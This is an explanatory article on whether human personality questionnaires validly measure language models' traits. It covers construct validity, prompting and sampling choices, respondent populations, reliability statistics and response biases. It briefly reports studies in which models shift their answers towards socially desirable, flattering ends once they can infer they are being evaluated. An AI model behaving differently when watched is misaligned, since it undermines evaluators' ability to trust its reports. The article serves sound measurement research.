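# Testing whether questionnaires measure an AI model's traits or attitudes: multitrait-multimethod and factor-analytic validation

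## What construct validation asks, and how a language model is given a questionnaire

Researchers often try to describe a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. For example, the model reads the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and picks an answer between "disagree strongly" and "agree strongly". If it agrees with this statement and others like it, the researchers report a high score for extraversion and may conclude that the model is extraverted. Psychologists use construct validation to decide whether such a conclusion is justified. They developed it for human test-takers, starting in the 1950s, and several of its assumptions fit language models poorly.

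Extraversion is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from several indicators. Statisticians call a construct a latent variable when they include it in an equation as an unobserved quantity underlying the answers. Each statement or question is an item, and the items scored together for one construct make up a scale. Extraversion is also a trait, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. An attitude is a lasting evaluation, for or against, of some object, policy or outcome. Researchers test models for attitudes too, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) covers tests of sexism, racism and morality. The respondent is whatever fills one row of the data, which in psychology is a person but here can be a model, a character that the model plays, or a single run of the model.

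Any score combines what the respondent answers consistently with random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is consistent, so a reliability of 0.80 means that a fifth of the variance is random error. Reliability doesn't show what the consistent part measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a test of skill at interpreting data whose scores depended heavily on something other than that skill, a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true" whatever the item was about. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

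### The Big Five and its two inventories

The traits that researchers most often look for in models are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace them to the idea that the personal characteristics people care about end up as words in their language. In 1936 the psychologists Allport and Odbert collected from a dictionary almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Later researchers had people rate themselves and their peers on much shorter lists, and repeatedly found five broad groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together.

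The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* measures the five with 44 short items, each of which completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who".

| Trait | Items | An item that raises the score | An item that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8 | Is outgoing, sociable | Tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | 9 | Is generally trusting | Starts quarrels with others |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
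| Neuroticism | 8 | Worries a lot | Remains calm in tense situations |
| Openness | 10 | Is original, comes up with new ideas | Has few artistic interests |

Respondents answer each item from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the scores for the items in the last column, so that a 5 counts as a 1, and then averages the scores on each scale. Reversing partly corrects for respondents who agree with everything. Three of the eight extraversion items are reversed, so someone who answers 4 throughout scores 3.25, close to the midpoint.

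The other common inventory, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items and divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets with ten items apiece. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) describes how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built it as a free stand-in for a commercial questionnaire. For each facet, Goldberg searched a pool of 1,252 items for those whose answers correlated most strongly with people's scores on the commercial version. In people, the resulting scales had an average reliability of 0.80 and an average correlation of 0.73 with the scales they imitated. The items, which include "Love large parties" and "Worry about things", belong to the International Personality Item Pool. Because this collection is in the public domain, the inventory is free to use, and its items are likely to have appeared in models' training data.

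Throughout this history, the data came from people. Items were grouped into the same scale because answers to them correlate across people.

### A construct and its network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl explain their proposal with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X could just as well measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and vocational aim, but it hardly does. These results could have contradicted the anxiety interpretation, but they favor it over ambition.

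Those results were relevant because of a theory about how anxiety relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called the interlocking laws of such a theory a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). The laws can connect constructs to observable things such as sweating, constructs to each other, or observable things to each other. A construct is scientifically acceptable only if at least some of the laws in its network involve something observable. On this view, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws it appears in, so a new construct with few laws is vague.

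Validation then works like the testing of any theory. The researcher adds to the network the claim that test X measures anxiety, derives a prediction and collects data. If the prediction holds, the researcher may keep the claim, though never as proved. If it fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one, and a single failure does not show which. (A rival account of validity asks whether the attribute causes the answers, and cares less about the network.)

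In people, extraversion has a well-established network of relations to other traits and behavior, but it is not obvious that such a network exists for a model. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an "attribute of people", and a model has no physical signs, such as sweaty palms, to check. Researchers can test whether the human network also holds for models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) did this with 18 models. Besides the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, it used 11 tests of related constructs, including emotion, aggression, values and creativity, and checked whether the scores correlated as they do in people, where, for instance, agreeableness goes with low aggression. Alternatively, researchers can write a new network for models, which means specifying in advance what an extraverted model would do.

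Either way, the network has to be public. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Much of the disagreement about whether models have personalities seems to come from people defining "personality" differently.

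It also follows that a questionnaire can be valid for people without being valid for models. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Decades of evidence about the BFI support inferring people's traits from their answers. A researcher who gives the same 44 items to a model is making a different inference, which that evidence does not cover. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) start from this gap in *Personality Without Persons?*, noting that psychologists developed and validated the inventories on humans and that it remains unclear whether they apply to models. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever did what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown even for people.

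### Putting the items to a model

A person can fill out a questionnaire with paper and a pencil, but to give one to a language model, the researcher has to make a series of decisions, most of which can change the score.

Serapio-García and colleagues assembled each prompt, the text that the model receives, from parts. One example tells the model to answer in a way that matches a short self-description by someone who blogs about salt water aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. It then introduces the "talkative" item with "Thinking about the statement" and asks for a rating from A ("strongly disagree") to E ("strongly agree"). They combined 50 self-descriptions, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale into 1,250 variations, which, with 419 items, produced 523,750 answers per model. They needed this variety because reliability and correlation are calculated from differences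 between sets of answers, and a model that always returned the same set would provide no differences to analyze.

The wording also affects the answers. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, two research groups found in 2024 that models answered personality tests differently when the researchers changed the prompt but not its meaning, reversed the order of the options or negated the items.

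Next the researcher has to get an answer from the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researcher can look up the probabilities of the five options. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.25 for the answers 1 to 5. Taking the most likely option gives a score of 4, while weighting each option by its probability gives 3.75. If the researcher instead lets the model write its answer, the model picks an option at random according to these probabilities, so the result varies from run to run. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the amount of variation by raising each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The answer 4 comes up 45 per cent of the time at *T* = 1, about 68 per cent at *T* = 0.5, and practically always as *T* approaches zero. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different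 scores, or very different amounts of spread, because they obtained the answers differently.

Serapio-García and colleagues recorded the most likely option as the model's answer. For Google's PaLM models they could read the probabilities, and for the others they used software that restricts the output to the permitted answers. This makes the results reproducible. They concede that people mostly use models to write text, and that written answers might give a more realistic picture.

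The researcher can open a fresh conversation for every item or give the whole questionnaire in one conversation, where each answer depends on the text of all the earlier ones. Serapio-García and colleagues chose fresh conversations so that neither the order of the items nor the growing length of the prompt could affect the answers. A single conversation is closer to how psychologists test people, who remember their earlier answers. But it also gives the model more evidence that someone is evaluating it, because the model sees many personality items instead of one. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that answers to Big Five surveys move towards the socially desirable end once models can infer that they are being evaluated.

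A self-description like the aquarium blogger's is a persona prompt, which is text that tells the model to answer as a described person. Some researchers use one to create variety, others use one to test whether they can raise or lower a trait, and others leave it out to get the model's default answers. These are different experiments, even if the researchers all say they measured the same model's extraversion.

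Models also refuse to answer some items. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which models frequently declined to answer personality items, and points out that "I leave my belongings around" doesn't sensibly apply to a program. Researchers can drop refused items, ask again, or restrict the output so that the model cannot refuse. Restricting the output always produces a number, even for items where it means very little.

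The results also depend heavily on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Serapio-García and colleagues compared both versions of PaLM at 62 billion parameters. The base model's answers were markedly unreliable, while the instruction-tuned version's reliabilities averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

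### Three claims a score might support

A researcher who finds a high extraversion score might only want to claim that the model can portray an extravert. Strong evidence supports claims of this kind. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote persona prompts from 104 trait adjectives, graded into nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median scores of their largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Their validity evidence also bears mainly on portrayal, because every row of that data came from a model answering as one of 50 described people. The abstract of *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes models whose style can "mimic" human traits. Serapio-García used the same verb in the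 announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

A different claim is that the model describes itself consistently. To test this, the researcher assigns the model no character and checks whether its answers agree across items, wordings and occasions. Agreement would show that the self-description is stable, but not that it is accurate, just as a person can consistently call themselves easy-going without being so.

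The claim that the model has the trait requires the most evidence. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues test this claim against six characteristics that psychologists use to define a personality trait. A trait is internal, stays fairly stable over time, holds across situations, distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour, and summarises that behaviour well. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six. Scores vary with the prompt. Most models have a similar, flattering profile, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism, so the scores do little to distinguish them. Self-reports predict behaviour in some studies but not in others.

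This is a serious case, but "not fully met" covers both evidence against a characteristic and a lack of evidence. For stability over time, the problem is mostly a lack of evidence. The studies that found similar scores on repeated testing did not report the coefficients needed to judge stability, and one other study found limited stability. The swings in scores under persona prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people change their answers on request too. Cronbach and Meehl knew of studies that told some respondents to be truthful and others to impress an employer. They held that large swings of this kind limit how far a score reflects typical behaviour, which counts against the test more than against the existence of a trait. Swings that follow a trivial rewording are stronger evidence against a trait, because nobody asked the model to pretend.

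Zierahn and colleagues do not rule out that models have lasting characteristics of their own. Possible examples include how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts. Neither is one of the Big Five, so measuring them would require new questionnaire items and a new network of predicted relationships to test them against.

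## Choosing the respondents: different models, personas, or repeated runs of one model

Most predictions in a nomological network are about correlations, which can only be calculated across a set of respondents. If extraversion correlates 0.5 with cheerfulness, respondents who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In psychology the respondents are usually people, but a researcher who studies language models can use different models, different personas on one model, or repeated runs of one model. The same two questionnaires can correlate strongly in one of these populations and not at all in another.

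### The three populations

Testing many models is the closest design to what psychologists do with people. The researcher gives each model the questionnaire, usually without a persona, and enters one row of data per model. Scores vary because developers chose different training data, model sizes and methods of further training. Only this design can support the claim that a model has a trait in the ordinary comparative sense, in which one person is more extraverted than another, and that claim also requires evidence about behaviour. The researcher has to make two doubtful assumptions, that the models differ enough to rank and that each is a separate case rather than a near copy of another.

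With many personas on one model, each row holds the answers that the model gives as one described person. The variance comes from the descriptions and from how the model turns them into answers. Serapio-García and colleagues worked this way. Such data can support the claim that the model portrays people realistically. Treating the rows as separate individuals is questionable, though, because one set of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) produced all of them. If the agreeable personas are less aggressive, the reason may simply be that the model was trained on a lot of text about agreeable people.

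The remaining option is to run one model many times. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this with 11 models. They combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and used each combination with two versions of every task, which gave 54 rows of data per model. A model's rows differ only because of chance and the settings. They are suited to testing whether the model describes itself consistently, but they may not meet the assumption that respondents differ in the trait.

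Correlations are also poorly suited to repeated runs. A perfectly consistent model gives the same answers every time, so its scores have no variance to correlate, and the spread of the scores is a better measure of consistency. If the researcher opens a fresh conversation for every item and keeps the prompt and settings fixed, the model's answers to two items in the same run are independent random draws. Their expected correlation across runs is therefore zero, whatever the model is like. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this independence in rough numerical estimates, where the errors of two draws from the same model, measured from their average for the question, correlated between -0.010 and 0.032. Any real correlation across runs must therefore come from settings that the researcher varied or from answers that share a conversation.

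### Between individuals and within one

Fast typists make fewer typos than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more typos when typing faster. The correlation between speed and errors is therefore negative across people and positive within each person, and a researcher who knew only the first correlation would wrongly advise typists to speed up to reduce errors. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) takes this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker.

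The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychologists should expect such mismatches. Molenaar and Ram (2009), in *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes*, distinguish the R-technique, which pools many people's scores from one occasion, from the P-technique, which pools one person's scores over many occasions. Theorems from physics give the conditions under which the two must agree. The process has to be stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and the dependence between successive measurements stay constant over time, and every person has to follow the same dynamics. A process that meets both conditions is ergodic. If either fails, the structure found across people may have no relation to the structure within any of them. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* shows how demanding these conditions are by pointing out that if smoking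 were ergodic and 20 per cent of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20 per cent of their life.

The second condition also requires every person to have the same average on each variable. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of a group in which every person feels less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. People who drink more may still be more anxious than those who drink less, because people differ in their average drinking and average anxiety. A trait cannot meet this requirement. If extraversion is a lasting difference between people, their averages differ and the process is not ergodic.

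Data from people mostly support Molenaar's view. Fisher and colleagues compared the two kinds of variation in six samples, most with repeated reports of mood or symptoms. Averages for groups and individuals were fairly similar, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* highlights their finding that fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people, but were uncorrelated within some individuals and negatively correlated within a few.

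Fresh runs of a language model with the same settings are stationary because its weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. A language model therefore meets this condition better than a person does, but different models do not follow the same dynamics. Using 54 rows of data per model, Kocielnik and colleagues correlated what each model reported about its intentions with what it then did in the same conversation. The correlation averaged 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and -0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from one developer, so a pooled figure would not accurately describe either model.

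A persona study can be read as using either the P-technique or the R-technique. If the model is the individual, the personas are occasions, and the study applies the P-technique to a single case, so it can't show how models differ. If each persona is an individual, the study applies the R-technique to invented people. Its results then don't support conclusions about any one persona, and they are poor evidence of the model's own traits, though they may show which traits the model portrays as going together.

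A correlation across personas describes how a model turns descriptions into answers. If extraversion and agreeableness are positively correlated, descriptions that raise the model's score on one tend to raise its score on the other. This does not show how extraverted the model itself is, or whether more extraverted models are more agreeable. Suppose ten models all give sociable personas high scores on both traits, but the developers who train hardest for politeness produce assistants that are more agreeable and more reserved than the rest. The correlation would then be positive across personas within each model, but negative across the ten models.

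The same gap affects claims about causes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden argued in 2003 that differences in a latent variable can cause differences in scores between people, but that the standard measurement model does not support the claim that one person's position on the variable causes that person's answers. The model treats that position as a constant, and a constant does not covary with anything. On their view, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" is a disguised comparison between Einstein and someone else. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger's objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models. The corresponding claim about a language model is easier to test,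 because a researcher can alter the weights and ask the items again.

The two levels may still inform each other. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating the theory formally and working out what it implies at each level. For an AI model, the theory would have to state how both training and persona prompts shift a trait. The researcher could then test each prediction on the matching population.

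### Counting independent rows

Standard formulas for the precision of a correlation assume that the rows are independent. The 1,250 rows per model in the Serapio-García study came from only 50 biographies, each combined with 25 wordings of the instructions and the answer scale. Rows that share a biography are probably more alike than rows with different biographies.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) takes from Kish's work of 1965 and describes as the increase in sampling variance when observations correlate. For clusters of equal size it is

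design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of rows in a cluster. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters and not within them. With 25 wordings per biography and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13. Dividing 1,250 by 13 gives about 96 independent rows. A correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 with 1,250 independent rows, but 0.11 to 0.47 with 96. More wordings would hardly help, since the number of independent rows can never exceed 50 / 0.5 = 100. More biographies would.

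Strictly, this formula gives the loss of precision for an average. For a correlation, the loss depends on how strongly both scores cluster. If two scores are unrelated and each has an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7, which leaves about 179 rows. Neither figure accounts for any similarity between rows with the same wording. The researchers also had to reuse the same prompts for every questionnaire in order to pair the scores, so a biography that happens to push the model towards high numbers raises both scores.

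An ICC of 0.5 is realistic for some models. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) sampled each persona three times and measured seven features of the text. The average ICC was 0.505 for the most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, and 0.166 for the least consistent, MiniMax-M2-Her. These values come from repeated samples of writing, not from questionnaire answers or new wordings. If the lower ICC applied to the 1,250 rows, the first formula would give about 251 independent rows, but that would be no improvement because more than four fifths of the variance would be noise.

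Models form clusters too. Developers build several models from one base model, and different developers train on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also make more similar errors. But two later results suggest that a model's family is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of 15 models on rough estimates correlated 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen.

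Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. This figure applies to pooling votes, where an error that all the models share does not average out. It does not mean that nine models in a personality study count as two. In a correlation over models, a tendency that all of them share equally moves every score by the same amount and cancels. It reduces how much the models differ, but does not create false precision. That happens when some models are more alike than others and the researcher treats them all as independent.

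The safest course is to measure how closely the models resemble each other. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, and correlated their answer profiles. GLM and Kimi, which come from two different Chinese companies, correlated at 0.95. Llama 3.1 and Hermes, which share base weights and differ only in later training, correlated at 0.05. But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37 per cent of the questions, so its profile may have been mostly noise, and the low correlation is weak evidence that related models are independent.

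### When models hardly differ

A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. If every model gets the same score, a standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. One question format in Hung's study asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Claude answered zero on every item that Hung could score, so it had no profile to compare with another model's. In the Serapio-García study, one model gave the same answer to two items in all 1,250 rows, and the researchers had to remove those items to compute its reliability.

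Small differences between models cause more trouble than no differences, because the software still returns a correlation. Suppose the true scores of 20 models have a variance of 0.01 on each of two scales, and random error adds 0.09. Each scale then has a reliability of 0.1. Random error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.08. With 20 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about -0.38 to 0.50. Two studies of the same models could therefore report clear correlations in opposite directions.

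This appears to be usual for the Big Five, since Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between 244 models made up only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Results on other topics vary. Hung could fully analyse five of the eight models, and could not tell their differences from noise on four of the 15 outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of memory between conversations. On human oversight, the differences between models mostly held across question formats. So a lack of variance on one scale does not show that models are alike in everything, and a weak correlation over nearly identical models is no evidence that two constructs are unrelated. Averaging many runs per model would reduce random error, but not the effect of a question format that favours some models.

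### What has the trait

"The model is agreeable" could describe several things. Hung cites Long and colleagues, who separate the model, the instance (one running copy) and the persona, and warn that a questionnaire may fail to distinguish between them. A useful fourth category is the deployed assistant, which is the weights together with the system prompt and settings that users encounter. Testing each of the four requires a different sample of respondents.

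| What has the trait | One row is | Repeated measurements vary |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One trained network | System prompts, personas, settings and wordings |
| The deployed assistant | One product in one version | Conversations, with the system prompt held fixed |
| The persona | One described character | Conversations, wordings and, ideally, the model underneath |
| The single conversation | One conversation | Points within that conversation |

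If a trait belongs to the model's weights, scores should stay similar across persona prompts, and a score that changes with every persona is evidence against the trait. The same variation is expected if the trait belongs to the persona. Running a persona on several models would be a good test of it, because a score that changes with the model does not depend on the persona alone.

The choice of respondent also affects which existing data are relevant. Serapio-García and colleagues opened a fresh conversation for every item, so their data cannot show whether traits are coherent within a conversation. Testing that would require giving the whole questionnaire in one conversation. It is also debatable whether something that ends with the conversation lasts long enough to be called a trait.

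For most practical purposes, the deployed assistant seems the best respondent, because people use it and developers can change it. It is also the hardest to sample, because there are few widely used assistants, they resemble one another, and developers update them under the same name.

### For and against personas

Persona designs solve the problem that assistants in their default state provide little variance. Kocielnik and colleagues compared 30 personas with their grid of settings on the same 11 models. The personas produced more varied self-reports in half of the combinations of model and task, though seldom by much, and more stable self-reports across conversations in three quarters of them. Personas are also used outside research, since companies give their chatbots characters and users ask for others. Someone choosing a model to play a patient tutor needs evidence of how well models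 portray characters.

The argument against using personas as respondents is that they vary in a different way from people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites research finding that stable differences between people typically account for only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance in how people express the Big Five from moment to moment. A persona prompt gives the model the same description in every situation, as if that share were close to 100 per cent. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) gives the example of a city that tests a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore the city's text message but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Simulating that resident with a persona that "distrusts authorities" would suggest that no version of the warning works.

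Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce the part of people's behaviour that is specific to one person in one situation. A longer description does not help, because the model still receives only the description and the situation. In their tests against real data, fixed personas behaved much more uniformly across situations than people do. Their alternative first selects an identity that the situation brings out, such as parent or employee. It came closer to the real data but did not match them, and the person-specific part was near zero for every system they tested.

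These results are evidence against using personas as substitutes for people, but weaker evidence against using them to study portrayal, which does not require treating each row of data as a person. A tidy set of correlations across personas does not prove that the scores behave like human scores, because fixed descriptions remove much of the variation that makes human data untidy. Personas also seem to add variance mostly to what models report. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas did not bring behaviour in separate conversations into line with self-reports in any model where the two had diverged.

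### A procedure for choosing

1. Write the claim as a sentence whose subject is the thing that has the trait, for example "this assistant, in this version, is more agreeable than that one".
2. Make each row one of those things. Use personas for claims about portrayal, repeated runs without a persona for claims about consistent self-description, and many models for claims that models differ in a trait.
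3. Run a small pilot in which each respondent answers several times. If the differences between respondents are no larger than the differences between repetitions, correlations over those respondents will be meaningless, and the researcher needs other items or other respondents.
4. Find the clusters. With personas these are the biographies, and with models they are groups whose answers resemble each other, whatever their names. Compute the design effect, and when estimating uncertainty, resample whole clusters instead of single rows.
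5. If the claim is about models, test several models several times each, and calculate the correlation between models separately from the correlation within each. Kocielnik and colleagues separated the two in a check on their main analysis. If the two differ, report both and do not pool them.
6. Name the population next to the result. "Extraversion and cheerfulness correlate 0.6 over 50 personas on this model" is a claim that another researcher can check. "The model's extraversion correlates with its cheerfulness" leaves out which rows the number came from.

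## Estimating reliability, and finding consistency that no trait produced

Researchers estimate reliability as the share of variance in respondents' scores that is consistent. Language models' reliabilities are often as high as people's. But a model can also answer consistently because it favours one end of the answer scale or picks whatever sounds best, and the usual coefficients include both as reliable variance.

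### Alpha, omega, retesting and attenuation

The most common coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items it is

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the items' variances add up to, and alpha is zero. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. When all items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to the standardised alpha,

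alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two items, calculated after reversing the reverse-keyed ones. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.30 give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.10 give 6 / 6.9, or 0.87. So a long scale can have a good alpha even if its items barely correlate, and the IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each of the Big Five.

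Alpha equals the reliability only if all items reflect the construct equally strongly and their errors are independent. McDonald's omega drops the requirement of equal strength. The researcher fits a model with one factor, which gives each item a loading (the strength of its relation to the factor) and an error variance, and calculates

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances).

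Four standardised items with loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have an omega of 0.72 and an alpha of 0.66. The two are usually about this close, so a large gap is a warning that something is wrong with the data. Serapio-García and colleagues found such a gap for PaLM 62B, with an alpha of -0.55 and an omega of 1.00.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same respondents' scores on two occasions. Psychologists leave time between the tests so that people forget their answers. A model doesn't need this gap if each test is a new conversation, but at temperature zero the correlation can be close to 1 simply because that setting removes random sampling. To learn anything from a retest, the researcher has to change something that should not affect the scores, such as the wording or order of the items.

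Spearman's correction for attenuation uses the reliabilities to estimate what the correlation between two scales would be without random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other).

If the observed correlation is 0.35 and the reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.35 / √(0.70 × 0.80), or 0.47. The correction assumes that the errors on the two scales are independent and that the reliability estimates are accurate. The second assumption is risky for models. One questionnaire had alphas above 0.93, but its scores failed to predict the models' behaviour.

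### Agreeing or disagreeing with everything

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item. Psychologists call this habit of agreeing regardless of content acquiescence. On an extraversion scale with only forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, the model scores 4 and looks fairly extraverted. On a balanced scale, half the items are reverse-keyed, so their 4s count as 2s and the model scores a neutral 3. That score is misleading too, because the model agreed both that it is talkative and that it is quiet.

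The contradiction becomes visible if the researcher averages the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, before reversing anything. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of the scale's midpoint, a trait that pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, a bias that pushes both in the same direction, and random error. If *F* and *R* are the two averages, then

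trait = midpoint + (*F* − *R*) / 2,

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − midpoint.

The model that always answers 4 has *F* and *R* both equal to 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias is 1. A real extravert with an *F* of 4 and an *R* of 2 has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias.

The correlation between these two averages is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *F* then have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models without personas and compared them with 20,993 people. Across the Big Five, the correlations ran from -0.69 to -0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The researchers calculated that bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the combined variation in trait and bias among models, and 9 to 16 per cent among people.

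Bias of this kind can produce a high alpha. Suppose a group of models do not differ in the trait, only in how much they favour high numbers. This bias has a variance of 1, and random error adds another 1 to each item. Ten forward-keyed items then correlate 0.5 with each other, which gives an alpha of 0.91. If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out of the total score and alpha falls to -1.11. Two ten-item scales for unrelated traits, both entirely forward-keyed, would correlate 0.91 in these models because of the shared bias. Spearman's correction divides that correlation by the square root of 0.91 × 0.91 and raises it to 1.00, as if the two scales measured the same thing.

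Real data look much like this. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks for personality and risk-taking that differed in their proportion of reverse-keyed items. Where all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was near zero, and some alphas were negative. Across all 29, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated -0.95 with the average correlation between items in the models, compared with -0.41 in people. The pattern held for all ten prompting methods they tested, including reversing the order of the answer options and leaving earlier items in the conversation.

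This is strong evidence against reading high alphas on one-directional scales as signs of a trait, but it has two limits. First, the 81 to 90 per cent is a share of the differences between models. If developers all train towards a similar profile, the trait differences will be small, and even a modest bias will account for most of the variation. Second, the sample consists mostly of small models. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and five models gave the same number to every item of the IPIP-NEO. The ten proprietary models were less biased. The typical size of their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about double on openness and extraversion.

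The direction of the bias also differs, since people mostly lean towards agreeing, while models can lean either way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, for example whether a contract clause is valid, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no version increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31 to 203 per cent. Braun then asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, and "no" still became more common in four of the five models. The models apparently favoured the word, whatever it meant. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Meyer and colleagues also found bias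 in both directions. A correction that assumes yes-saying, as is reasonable for people, would therefore make some models' scores less accurate.

### Answers that make a good impression

Reverse-keyed items do not help against social desirability, the tendency to choose the answer that makes the respondent look good. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "Is generally trusting" and disagrees with "Starts quarrels with others", as an agreeable respondent would. The calculation above therefore counts this bias as trait.

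Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure the tendency in models, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of varying size, each in a new conversation. When the batch size increased from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved by an average of 0.82 points on the 5-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, always in the flattering direction. Neuroticism, for instance, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

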